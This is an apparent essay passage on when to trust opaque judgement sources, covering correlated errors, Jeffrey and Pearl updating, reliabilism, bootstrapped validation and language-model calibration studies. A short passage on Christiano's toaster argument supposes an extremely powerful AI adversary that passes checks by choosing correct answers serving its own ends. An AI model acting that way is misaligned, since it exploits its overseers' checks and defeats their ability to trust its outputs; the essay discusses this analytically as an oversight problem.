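A second nurse on the neonatal ward, with the same rates, looks at the infant and also gives a warning. Suppose the two nurses' errors are independent given the truth. This means that among infected infants, and separately among healthy ones, the first nurse's verdict doesn't help predict the second's. The physician can then multiply the odds by 9 again, to 81:4, which makes the probability of infection about 95%.

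But if the second nurse overheard the first and repeated her, she would have given the warning whether or not the infant was infected. Her warning then has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 69%. A physician who multiplies the odds by 9 anyway counts the same evidence twice.

In general, the second warning multiplies the odds by

P(W<sub>2</sub> | I, W<sub>1</sub>) / P(W<sub>2</sub> | ¬I, W<sub>1</sub>).

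If the second nurse repeats the first nurse's verdict in a random half of cases and judges for herself in the rest, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, and the probability rises to about 80%.

The two warnings sound the same in all of these cases. The nurses' separate track records don't distinguish the cases either, because a nurse who always copies a good one has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the nurse she copies. A joint record is more useful. Among 80 healthy infants, two independent nurses would both raise a false alarm for the same infant less than once on average, while a nurse and her copyist would do so eight times.

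Even a joint record covers only the kinds of case that have already occurred. Suppose the same teacher taught both nurses that mottled skin is a sign of infection, and while they were building up their records, it nearly always was. Then the heating fails, several healthy infants develop mottled skin from the cold, and both nurses warn about all of them. To anticipate these false alarms, the physician would have to know what each nurse had learned from, which their verdicts do not include.

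Asking several language models the same question provides less evidence when their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for models that were individually accurate, and for models with the same developer or base architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Each pair's errors had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, whereas the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. It concludes that asking all three is only slightly more informative than asking one.

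The overlap between two models' mistakes can also be small. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) had models answer difficult science questions five times each and measured how often a pair made the same mistake. Across four pairs, the score ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can attract two otherwise dissimilar models.

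Asking the same module twice is sometimes worthwhile. A network that always returns the same score for the same position adds nothing the second time, but people are less consistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests. The researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, and on new cases these models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves. Kahneman and Klein say the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians' judgements varied a great deal at random. Averaging a clinician's repeated answers would reduce that variation, but it would not correct a mistake the clinician makes every time.

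Double counting can happen with a single verdict, too. Perhaps the physician arrived at 20% because the infant had a slight fever, and the nurse's impression was partly a response to the same fever. The physician then needs the nurse's rates among infants with a slight fever, which may be worse than her rates across the whole ward.

### Updating when there is nothing definite to learn

The standard Bayesian method is to condition on a proposition that one has learned for certain. The physician can do this because she knows for certain that the nurse gave a warning. The nurse became more confident that the infant was infected when she looked at it, but she cannot name what she saw, so she has no such proposition to condition on. Konek's *The Art of Learning* gives the similar example of a histopathologist who looks at stained cells and becomes 80% confident that they are a certain type of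 cancer, without knowing which features convinced her.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. An experience changes the probability of a proposition E to some new value x, and the probability of any other proposition X then becomes

P<sub>new</sub>(X) = x P<sub>old</sub>(X | E) + (1 − x) P<sub>old</sub>(X | ¬E).

Suppose the nurse's probability of infection rises from 20% to 69%. She thinks an infected infant has a 50% chance of needing a ventilator and any other infant a 5% chance, so her probability that this infant will need one rises from 14% to 36%. Konek gives two conditions for using the rule. The nurse must accept the new value x as it stands, and her experience must not change the probability of X given E or given ¬E, a condition known as rigidity.

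The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method, virtual evidence, takes a likelihood ratio λ as its input and leaves the final probability to the calculation. The nurse proceeds as if she had learned some unnamed piece of evidence that is λ times as probable if E is true as if it is false:

P<sub>new</sub>(E) = λ P<sub>old</sub>(E) / [λ P<sub>old</sub>(E) + 1 − P<sub>old</sub>(E)].

With λ = 9 and a prior of 20%, this again gives 69%. With a prior of 5%, it gives 32%, whereas a Jeffrey update to 69% gives 69% whatever the prior was.

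In an example from Jacobs, the two methods give very different answers. Someone reads a disease test in the dark and is 80% sure that the result was positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% probability of disease, and Pearl's method gives 3%. The probability of disease is 15% after a positive result and 0.1% after a negative one, and Jeffrey's rule averages these with weights of 80% and 20%. Pearl's method instead treats the 80% as a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 in favor of a positive result. Because only about 6% of all results are positive, the probability that this one was positive is then only 20%.

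The right answer depends on what "80% sure" means. Jeffrey's rule is appropriate if the reader has already taken into account that positive results are rare, and Pearl's if he means only that the strip looked positive. Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct beliefs to a new state of affairs and Pearl's to add new evidence to them, though he admits this guidance is vague. The same ambiguity affects any module that returns a percentage, because the reasoner may not know whether the percentage already includes a prior.

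Neither method solves the problem of double counting. Applying Pearl's method twice with a ratio of 9 raises the probability to 95%, even if the second verdict was a copy of the first. With Jeffrey's rule, a second verdict that sets the probability to 69% again leaves it unchanged, even if that verdict was independent. The result of Jeffrey's rule also depends on the order of the inputs. If one input sets the probability of infection to 69% and another sets it to 40%, the later one replaces the earlier one, whereas Pearl's ratios can be multiplied in any order.

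Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, illustrates the difficulty with the example of a tablecloth in a dimly lit room. A first glance raises someone's probability that the cloth is green from 0.3 to 0.6. A second glance from the same place should change that probability little, but one from another angle should change it more. Someone who remembered the 0.6 but nothing about the first glance could not tell how much weight to give the second.

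### Can one simply condition on the message?

Jeffrey's wider position, which he called radical probabilism, is that a rational change of belief need not begin with anything certain or follow a fixed rule. The usual argument for always conditioning is that anyone who plans to update differently can be led to accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. That argument assumes that the person has a plan and that whoever offers the bets knows it. Defenders of Jeffrey's position reply that people often cannot predict how they will change their minds, particularly when they do so by thinking longer.

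If a module returns "probably prime" for a large number, the reasoner has no new empirical observation about the number to condition on. The rules of arithmetic already determined whether the number is prime, and the reasoner lacked only the computing time to work it out. The reasoner may still want to move its probability that the number is prime to 95% and adjust its other beliefs to match.

One limit on this freedom is that a present probability should equal the weighted average of the probabilities one expects to have later. The physician meets this condition. She expects a warning with a probability of 26%, which would raise her probability to 69%, and silence with a probability of 74%, which would lower it to about 3%. The weighted average is 20%, her prior. Virtual evidence is also useful in practice because an expert who can't explain her grounds can still pass on a ratio, which listeners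 with different priors can each combine with their own.

The obvious reply is that the reasoner did learn something for certain, namely that a particular module sent the message "probably prime". Schwarz develops a version of this reply by asking how one would design a robot that searches for mushrooms. The robot's light sensor produces the same signal for a small cube nearby and a larger one further away. If the designer fixed the probabilities the robot assigns after each signal, the signal would erase whatever the robot had learned before. A better design gives the robot estimates of how probable each signal is in each situation. The robot can then condition on the signal itself, and a bare tag such as "A" is enough to represent it. Schwarz also shows that a Jeffrey update whose inputs come from these estimates gives the same result.

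This reply is convincing for a module that delivers its verdicts as separate messages, and the physician treated the nurse's warning this way. It also lets the reasoner record which module sent each message, information it needs to avoid double counting. But the reasoner must estimate how probable each message would be if the verdict were true and if it were false. If the message is of a new kind, there may be no past data to base the estimate on, and a reasoner that supplies a likelihood ratio anyway is in effect using virtual evidence.

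The inputs to Jeffrey's rule raise a more serious problem. David Christensen, in *Confirmational Holism and Bayesian Epistemology* (1992), objected that the effect of an experience should always depend on a person's background beliefs. Konek illustrates the objection with a man whose left arm begins to tingle. How much this should worry him depends on the state of his heart and on whether he has been leaning on his elbow. Jeffrey's rule cannot represent this dependence, because it takes the new probability of a heart attack as the output of a "black box". Jeffrey accepted this. He thought that people learn through professional training to turn what they perceive into sensible probabilities, and that a formal theory had nothing to add. Christensen considered this a gap, since it leaves part of what justifies the final belief outside the theory.

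Konek also presents a related objection by the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg. Suppose a faulty lamp makes every infant look ill, so the nurse gives a warning about all of them. Before anyone consults her, the state of the lamp is irrelevant to whether this infant is infected. Rigidity keeps the probability of a faulty lamp the same for infected and healthy infants, so the lamp is still irrelevant after a Jeffrey update. Learning about the fault would therefore leave the probability of infection at 69%, when it should return to 20%. A physician who conditions on the warning can avoid this mistake if she knows how the nurse judges under that lamp, because the warning would then be equally probable for infected and healthy infants, so its ratio would be 1.

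In *Philosophical Studies*, Brian Miller responds to Weisberg that conditioning is only one part of the Bayesian account of learning from perception, and that the other part can make an irrelevant fact relevant. That may rescue the Bayesian account, but a reasoner with an opaque module would still need a way to adjust the module's input after learning about the lamp.

### Which cases the track record covers

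Every infant belongs to many groups, and the nurse's hit and false-alarm rates may differ between them. Suppose that four-fifths of the infants on the ward were born at full term and one-fifth very prematurely, and that infection is equally common in both groups. The nurse has a hit rate of 97.5% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5% for full-term infants, but 60% and 40% for premature ones. Over the whole ward, these rates average 90% and 10%. A warning then means a 91% probability of infection for a full-term infant and 27% for a premature one. The 69% figure is correct only for someone who does not know which group the infant belongs to.

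This seems to favour the narrowest class available, but narrow classes contain few cases. Of 100 infants on this ward, only four would be both premature and infected. If the nurse warned about two of them, her true hit rate could still be far above or below 50%. Someone has to decide which differences between infants are likely to matter, which takes some knowledge of infections and of nurses.

Kahneman and Klein think most experts have "fractionated expertise", meaning they are skilled at some parts of their job and poor at others. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A single success rate for an auditor or a forecaster would hide these differences.

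Often nobody has measured any rates. Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein, who studied its successes among firefighters and other professionals, agreed on two conditions for the development of skilled intuition:

- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, even if the expert cannot say what they are.
- The expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and good feedback.

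A fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse can meet both conditions, because a collapse probably has early signs and an experienced commander has attended many fires. But his intuition may be unreliable in a skyscraper fire where the steel's heat shielding is damaged in an unusual way, because he has had no chance to learn what happens then. A trader's feeling about a share price fails the first condition, since any publicly available information that predicted the price would already have changed it. Both conditions can be met even when chance affects the outcome. Poker players, for example, can become skilled even though they often lose hands they were right to bet on.

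Feedback can also be misleading. A track record is evidence of skill only if the verdict did not help to bring about the outcome. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had an intuition that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he did not wash his hands between patients. Many of them developed typhoid because he had infected them, so his hit rate would have looked excellent.

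The two conditions help in judging whether a module's measured record is likely to hold for new cases, or whether it makes sense to expect any skill at all. They cannot replace that record, because they do not provide a hit rate. Even a good record in a regular environment may not hold for inputs that someone has designed to fool the module.

### What a stated confidence adds

Some modules return a confidence with each verdict, but this may be a poor substitute for a track record. Kahneman and Klein warn against making that substitution with people. People's confidence often depends on whether the information fits together, regardless of how good it is, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make someone very confident.

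A module's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the module's verdicts are right, so that 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct. A common measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a module can have an error of zero and still be unable to separate right answers from wrong ones. If 20% of the infants on the neonatal ward are infected, a module that returned a 20% probability of infection for every infant would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the physician identify which infants are infected.

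The Brier score exposes this weakness. It is the average of (c − z)², where c is the stated probability and z is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The module that always returns 20% and a module that returns 69% whenever the nurse gives a warning and 3% otherwise are both calibrated, but the first would score 0.16 and the second about 0.07.

Recent tests have found that language models' stated confidence is an uneven guide to their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a question set with four levels of difficulty, set by the width of the permitted margin in years. With a margin of 20 years, the models' average confidence was 80.5% and they were right 92.0% of the time, so they were underconfident. As the margin narrowed, their confidence did not fall enough, and they moved towards overconfidence. A user who learned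 from the easy questions to read 80% as 92% would therefore make the confidence figures for the harder questions less accurate.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random answers, even though their accuracy was reasonable. A model's general accuracy is thus a poor basis for deciding how far to trust the confidence it attaches to a particular answer.

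Calibration also depends on the prior. Suppose the nurse moves to a ward where only 5% of infants are infected, and her hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. A module that had learned to return 69% after each of her warnings should now return 32%, and its confidence will be far too high until someone corrects it.

A module sometimes contains a better estimate of whether its answer is right than the one it returns. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal states include a well-calibrated estimate of this, but that the confidence they state in words is encoded almost independently of it. A reasoner that receives only the text therefore gets the less accurate estimate.

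## Whether a good track record is enough to justify a belief

Suppose a hospital has measured the neonatal nurse's warnings and found a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate. The physician can then calculate the probability of infection after a warning. But the physician may not be justified in believing that a particular infant is infected, since neither she nor the nurse can name anything about the infant that supports the belief.

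Reliabilism, a theory that the American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, implies that she can be. Frise (2018) gives a simplified statement of it: a belief is justified if and only if it is the output of a reliable belief-forming process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Perception usually meets this condition and guessing does not. For an intuition module, the argument runs as follows:

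1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. Accepting this module's verdicts is a reliable process.
3. Therefore, the beliefs that the reasoner forms by accepting the module's verdicts are justified, even if nobody can say how the module reaches them.

On Goldman's theory, premise 2 has to be true, but the reasoner does not have to know that it is. In an example from Durán and Formanek, Peter believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because he read it in an algebra textbook. He is justified because algebra is reliable, whether or not he could show this. The theory can therefore allow that small children know things by seeing them, although they have no views about the reliability of eyesight. The best-known objections to the theory are also about its not requiring the reasoner to know that premise 2 is true.

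### Norman and Mr Truetemp

In 1980, the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from his clairvoyance, but BonJour argues that Norman is irrational to hold it, because from his own point of view nothing supports it.

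In a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer (1990), a surgeon implants a tiny thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The device gives Truetemp accurate thoughts about the temperature, which he accepts without wondering where they come from or checking them against an ordinary thermometer. Lehrer concludes that when Truetemp correctly thinks it is 104 degrees, he does not know it. Lehrer was writing about knowledge, but the example also casts doubt on whether reliability is enough for justification.

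One reliabilist reply is that Goldman's original theory already required the person to have no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief. Norman could have reflected that people do not normally learn the President's whereabouts in this way, and that if he had such a power he would probably have noticed it before. This reply works for an adult with ordinary beliefs about how people find things out, but not for a reasoner that has no general beliefs about what its modules can do.

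In 1992, Goldman suggested that people judge a belief by comparing its source with a mental list of approved and disapproved processes. Clairvoyance resembles the disapproved ones, so people reject Norman's belief without considering how reliable he is. That may well explain their reaction, but it offers little help in judging a new kind of module that resembles nothing on the list. Jack Lyons (2009) instead argued that a belief that does not rest on other beliefs is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints. This condition rules out Truetemp's implant, though an ability that Norman had grown up with might still meet it.

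Suppose Norman now writes down his next 200 beliefs about the President's location, compares them with the newspapers, and finds that all 200 were right. It then seems reasonable for him to believe the next one, because he has gained the reason he lacked to think his ability is reliable, even though he still has no idea how it works. The physician who has measured the nurse's rates is in the same position.

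Philosophers who study intuition also disagree about whether reliability is enough to justify a belief. *Is Intuition Based On Understanding?* (Chudnoff 2012) distinguishes three views. The first is that intuitions justify beliefs because they are reliable. The second is that intuitions must be reliable to justify beliefs, but something other than their reliability provides the justification. The third, which Chudnoff has defended, is that an intuition can justify a belief because of what it is like to have it, even if intuitions of that kind are unreliable. The third view is of little use for a module that returns only a number, since the reasoner may not experience anything when receiving it.

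Even a reliabilist has to say what a process must do to count as reliable. If 1% of the infants on a ward were infected, a nurse who never gave a warning would be right in 99% of cases, although her verdict would not depend on the infants at all. A reliabilist also faces the generality problem. A nurse's error rates can differ from one group of infants to another, so the reliabilist has to say which description of her judgement picks out the process that counts. Chudnoff assumes that the relevant process is a natural kind that psychology would recognise and use in explanations, but a neural network may contain no such kinds that anyone can identify. He also holds that a process must be safe, meaning that if it were to produce a given intuition, the intuition would be true. Past results are evidence of safety, but a module can have a perfect record because nobody has yet given it a hard case.

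### Evidence that a computation is reliable

Durán and Formanek's version of the theory, computational reliabilism, requires researchers to have evidence of reliability. It replaces the process in Goldman's formula with a computer simulation. If the simulation is reliable and a belief results from it, the belief is justified. But a researcher who calls a simulation reliable because it passed a test must also be able to give reasons for trusting the test. Goldman's theory has no such requirement, and Durán and Formanek object that it therefore cannot explain why scientists put so much work into testing their methods.

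Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a computer simulation is reliable. The first combines verification, which checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, with validation, which compares its results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers run several differently constructed models and look for results that the models share. The third is the history of the techniques, including their failures. The fourth is expert judgement, which they consider weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic. They offer no measure of how much any source contributes.

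Their example of robustness analysis compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the territory into cells connected by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The share of the population affected was 5% to 10% larger in the second, which the researchers attributed to its simpler assumptions about who meets whom. The agreement on timing is evidence because the models could have disagreed. However, they started from exactly the same initial conditions, so their agreement doesn't rule out an error in those conditions, which would have affected both.

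Verification is hard to apply to a trained network. Programmers can confirm that the network multiplies correctly, but there are no equations for infection, or for Go, that its settings are supposed to solve. When Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*, he therefore sorts the evidence differently, into three types of indicator. The first is technical performance, such as a low error rate. The second is the use of established scientific concepts and theories in building the algorithm. The third is acceptance by scientific and other communities after debate, testing and replication.

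To show that performance alone is insufficient, Durán uses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from photos of their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that if it were shown pairs of one criminal and one non-criminal, it would rate the criminal's photo as more criminal in about 95% of them. To rule out that it had merely memorised its examples, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%.

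Durán argues that this shows at most that the network sorts photographs well. It does not justify believing that someone is a criminal because of his face, since criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network does not represent. A strict reliabilist could reach a similar conclusion without the second type of indicator, because if the two groups of photographs differed in some way unrelated to crime, the network might have learned that difference, and its record would not extend to other photographs. But a conflict with established knowledge gives a reason for doubt before the network fails. The same indicator, if applied too strictly, would count against the neonatal nurse, because nobody could connect her impressions to medical theory until someone found out what she was noticing.

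A module can also be reliable in one place only. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local clinicians' judgement. Durán accepts that his indicators can conflict but does not say which should take priority.

### Objections from machine learning

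In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises three problems: how warrant is supposed to pass from the indicators to the output, whether an explanation of an artefact's reliability can leave out its internal features, and opacity about errors. To illustrate the second, suppose a module recognises pneumonia in X-rays partly from the make of scanner, because the hospital with the sickest patients uses a particular one. Its record stays excellent until the hospital buys new scanners. Testing on other hospitals' images might have revealed the problem, but only if somebody had thought of scanners. Inspecting the module might have revealed it even if nobody had.

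Durán objects to demands for transparency by arguing that it would be circular to justify an output by the functions that produced it. That is correct if the proposed justification is simply that the functions ran. In the X-ray example, however, the inspector compares what she finds inside the module with independent knowledge about pneumonia, so the justification is not circular. Durán allows for something like this in a footnote, saying that methods for explaining an algorithm afterwards could in principle identify features that bear on justification.

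When a doctor and a model recommend different treatments, computational reliabilism seems to imply that the doctor should defer if the model is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers this solution and concludes that the theory is not yet enough to resolve the conflict. One reason to agree is that overall success rates are a poor guide to particular disagreements. Suppose the choice is always between two treatments, the model is right in 85% of cases and the doctor in 80%, and they disagree in 15%. The model must then be right in two-thirds of the disagreements. But if the patient has just mentioned an allergy that is not in the model's data, the doctor may nearly always be right in disagreements of this kind. Also, when developers update a model, the old version's record may not hold for the new one.

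*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. It holds that reliability gives a person defeasible reasons, which further information can override, to use a system's outputs in acting and deliberating further. On this view, a good record entitles the reasoner to use a verdict as an input, and the doctor who learns of the allergy can set aside the model's recommendation without denying that the model is reliable. The paper also proposes a new indicator, complementarity, which is present when a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone.

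### A test that the module cannot fail

To have evidence of reliability, someone must compare the module's verdicts with the truth. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel showed in 2000 how this can go wrong. A driver called Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge, which works, although she has never had any reason to think so. One day she reasons:

1. The gauge reads "full". (She can see that it does.)
2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
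3. So the gauge is right this time.

She repeats this on many days and at many fuel levels. Because the gauge was right every time, she concludes that it is reliable.

Under reliabilism, every step seems justified, because her eyesight, the gauge, the simple deduction in step 3 and the generalisation from many cases are all reliable. She would then be justified in believing that the gauge works, even though she has never measured the fuel in any other way. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most of them think it provides no justification. A gauge stuck on "full" would also have passed the test. Perfect agreement was certain whether or not the gauge worked, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the probability that the gauge is reliable.

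Some reliabilists accept the result, arguing that people cannot confirm basic sources of knowledge such as perception without using them. Others argue that each step of Roxanne's procedure is reliable but the procedure as a whole is not, because drivers who used it would approve of every gauge, including the broken ones. The second reply is more convincing, and it explains the flaw in the test, which is that no reading could have counted against the gauge.

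If a company has a module label 10,000 photographs and later tests the module on those labels, it will score 100% as long as it always gives the same answer to the same photograph, however many of the labels are wrong. The mistake is harder to notice if the company trains a second module on the labels and reports that it agrees with them 97% of the time. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, the second module has learned to repeat most of the errors. By contrast, suppose a module is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, and a separate labeller, whose errors are independent of the module's, is right about 90%. They will agree on only 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so this test gives a lower score than the other two even though it is sounder.

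AlphaGo Zero's search evaluates moves by averaging scores from its own network, so agreement between the search and the network is weak evidence that the network is right. The result of a finished game is stronger evidence, because the rules of Go determine the winner regardless of the network's scores. But when the program plays against itself, it tests those scores only on positions that its own play tends to reach.

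An independent check must therefore use labels from a source that can contradict the module when the module is wrong. The cases must also be selected independently of the module. If the hospital orders a blood test only after the nurse gives a warning, it will never discover the infections she missed, and her hit rate will appear to be 100%. There must also be a reason to trust the source of the labels. Roxanne could compare the gauge with the amount a petrol pump delivers, which is a good check if the pump is accurate. Durán and Formanek recognise that this leads to a chain of methods, each supporting the next, and leave open where it ends. In practice, the chain can be useful even if it doesn't end in anything certain, because a faulty pump and a faulty gauge are unlikely to agree day after day.

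### Each explicit step also rests on a verdict

Anyone can examine the steps of explicit reasoning, but they still have to recognise that each step follows from the ones before it, so explicit reasoning does not fully avoid these problems. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true, but it still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He can go on adding premises like this for ever, and the Tortoise will still have to draw the conclusion from them.

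In *The Rational Roles of Intuition*, Chudnoff argues that a person gains knowledge from an inference only if he draws it partly because he has an intuition that the premises support the conclusion. He imagines Smith, who has no special training in mathematics and knows that a certain cone and cylinder have the same base and height. Smith seems justified in inferring that the cylinder has the greater volume, but not that it has exactly three times the volume, though both conclusions are true. According to Chudnoff, the difference is that Smith can see that the first conclusion follows but not that the second does.

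Paul Boghossian objects that this leads back to the Tortoise's regress. To help him, Smith's insight that an inference is valid apparently has to serve as a premise. He would reason that the inference is valid, that anyone who knows an inference is valid and is justified in believing its premises may draw its conclusion, and that he may therefore draw this one. That reasoning is itself an inference, and he would need another insight to make it. Chudnoff adds that Smith would in any case have reached only the belief that he is entitled to the conclusion, and would not yet have drawn it.

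Chudnoff's own solution relies on a distinction between describing and directing, which he illustrates with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but the man's list directs the shopping and the detective's describes it. Chudnoff proposes that the intuition behind an inference does both. It represents the premises as supporting the conclusion and directs the thinker to draw that conclusion, so no extra premise is needed.

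This may stop the regress, but only by relying on an intuition that has no recorded grounds. A reliabilist can avoid the intuition by holding that a step is justified if people who make steps of that form rarely reach false conclusions from true premises. But then Smith would also be justified if he reliably jumped to "three times the volume" without any idea why, and he would be much like Norman, except that his ability would be in geometry. On either account, explicit reasoning ultimately depends on steps that the reasoner accepts without further argument.

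Explicit reasoning therefore differs from intuition in degree, as the example of doubling from 2 to 1,024 suggested, but the difference can be very large. A rule of inference such as "if P then Q; P; so Q" applies to every subject, and people have used it countless times. An intuitive verdict on one patient rests on a much narrower record. Someone who doubts a long step in an argument can often divide it into shorter ones, which different people can test separately. If the steps follow fixed formal rules, a simple program can check them.

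Chudnoff's paper mistakenly gives √7 + √10 > √3 + √17 as an example of a truth that most people can know only by calculation or from someone else. The inequality is false, since the left side is about 5.81 and the right side about 5.86. Few readers will see the mistake by looking at the formula, but anyone with a calculator can find it in a minute.

However, explicit reasoning can be less reliable than a good module. If an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, it is sound only about 37% of the time. A module that is right 90% of the time would be a better guide. If a second reader catches nine out of ten errors and the author corrects them, the argument is sound about 90% of the time. Most of this improvement comes from having steps that a second reader can check.

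### Trusting a component because of its origin

Besides a track record or an explicit argument, knowing where a module came from can be a reason to trust it. If Mr Truetemp learned that a competent surgeon had implanted a well-tested thermometer in his head, he would have good reason to trust his thoughts about the temperature, even if he had never checked them himself.

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in the discussion below the post *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, which concerns his proposal for building trustworthy AI out of learned components. Another participant had argued that nobody can fully understand a reasoning process that contains an opaque object, such as a machine-learned imitation of a person, and that the best one could do was show that its results were close enough to those of people reasoning under ideal conditions. Christiano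 asked whether this also ruled out using a toaster designed by an engineer less capable than him in every respect, if he watched the engineer for tricks and then confirmed that the toaster made toast. He would not understand the design process philosophically or mathematically, but he would still seem to have rational grounds for using the toaster.

The participant replied that people accept toasters because they have strong empirical evidence that using one hardly affects the outcome of their thinking. Christiano also mentioned a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The participant considered this safe for some purposes because the user can check the answer. Christiano doubted that this check would be enough if the answer came from an extremely powerful adversary, presumably because the adversary could choose whichever correct answer served its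 own ends. Similarly, subtle mistakes in a physics textbook may do little harm among ordinary people but a great deal if someone capable of exploiting them is around.

The toaster example is persuasive because the engineer is less capable than the observer, who would probably notice a hidden trick, and because the engineer chose the parts and knows what they are for. Neither condition clearly holds for a large neural network. Its developers choose the data and the training method, but the training process sets the network's numbers, and someone who watches the whole process sees only those numbers changing. The developers' honesty is therefore good evidence that they did not deliberately plant a fault, but much weaker evidence about what the network has learned.

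Durán and Formanek discuss Julian Newman's view that well-designed programs are not opaque, because their modular structure helps people find and correct errors. They reply that good design also hides information on purpose, so that a programmer can use one part without knowing how another works. Durán also points out that programmers never document every line of code. Knowing where a component came from can still replace some inspection, particularly if the reasoner knows which cases the component learned from and whether another module learned from the same ones.

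### Reasons that a module cannot take in

A reliable module can return a wrong verdict even though the rest of the system has the information to correct it. You know that your friend is frowning because of a headache, but at a glance you automatically believe that he is angry, because the system that recognises emotions cannot use what you know. Jenkin (2025), in *Encapsulated Failures*, examines whether an encapsulated belief like this is irrational. She starts from the requirement that beliefs respond to all the relevant reasons a person has, and considers two opposite positions. According to Lenience, encapsulated beliefs are exempt, since nobody can be required to do the impossible. According to Austerity, they are as irrational as any other belief that ignores a reason, because the structure of a person's mind is part of that person.

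Against Lenience, Jenkin describes an amateur chess player who knows the rule for castling, a joint move of king and rook. He has played long enough that he could have learned to recognise the opportunity at a glance, but he never did. When he looks at a board where castling is possible, he automatically believes that it is not. This seems somewhat irrational, because over the years his visual system could have absorbed what he knew, as a chess master's does. A beginner who does not know the rule makes the same mistake without being irrational.

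Jenkin objects to Austerity with the example of a pencil that looks bent in a glass of water. Someone who understands refraction may still briefly believe that the pencil is bent each time she glances at it, and this does not seem irrational. Jenkin also compares two employees with excellent reviews. One believes she is doing well but cannot stop feeling inadequate. The other feels confident but persistently believes she is about to lose her job. The second employee's belief seems more irrational than the first one's feeling, because emotions are more insulated from what a person knows.

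Jenkin's own position, Architectural Sensitivity, is that the requirement applies to encapsulated beliefs, but encapsulation makes violating it less irrational. This fits her examples well, though it relies on intuitive judgements about them, which themselves lack stated grounds. The chess player example also shows that time matters, because a module that cannot take in a reason today may still learn from it over months. Encapsulation is therefore a weaker excuse for a fault that further training could have removed.

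In a system with a separate reasoner, it also matters whether the failure lies in the module's verdict or in the reasoner's acceptance of it. Goldman's condition about other available processes applies to the acceptance. Suppose a mechanic tells Roxanne that her fuel gauge has begun to stick at "full". The warning doesn't change the gauge's reading, but Roxanne can take it into account. If she still believes the tank is full merely because the gauge reads "full", her belief is no longer justified, however accurate the gauge has been.

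## Checking a verdict by explicit steps

Roxanne could measure the fuel in her tank with a dipstick instead of relying on the gauge. The gauge's past accuracy would then no longer matter, because she would know the fuel level from the dipstick. Similarly, when an intuition module proposes an answer, a reasoner can sometimes use a separate procedure to check it in explicit steps before accepting it.

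### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Suppose someone asks a module for two factors of 8,051, and it returns 83 and 97. Anyone with a pencil can confirm this in a minute by multiplying them. A person without the module could divide 8,051 by one prime after another, but would succeed only at 83, the twenty-third prime. The difference in effort between checking and finding an answer grows quickly for larger numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but no publicly known method can recover them from their product in a practical amount of time on today's computers.

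The person who checks the answer needs no track record for the module. Let r be the share of the module's proposals that are right, and let ε be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong one. If the checker always accepts right proposals, then

P(right | accepted) = r / [r + (1 − r)ε].

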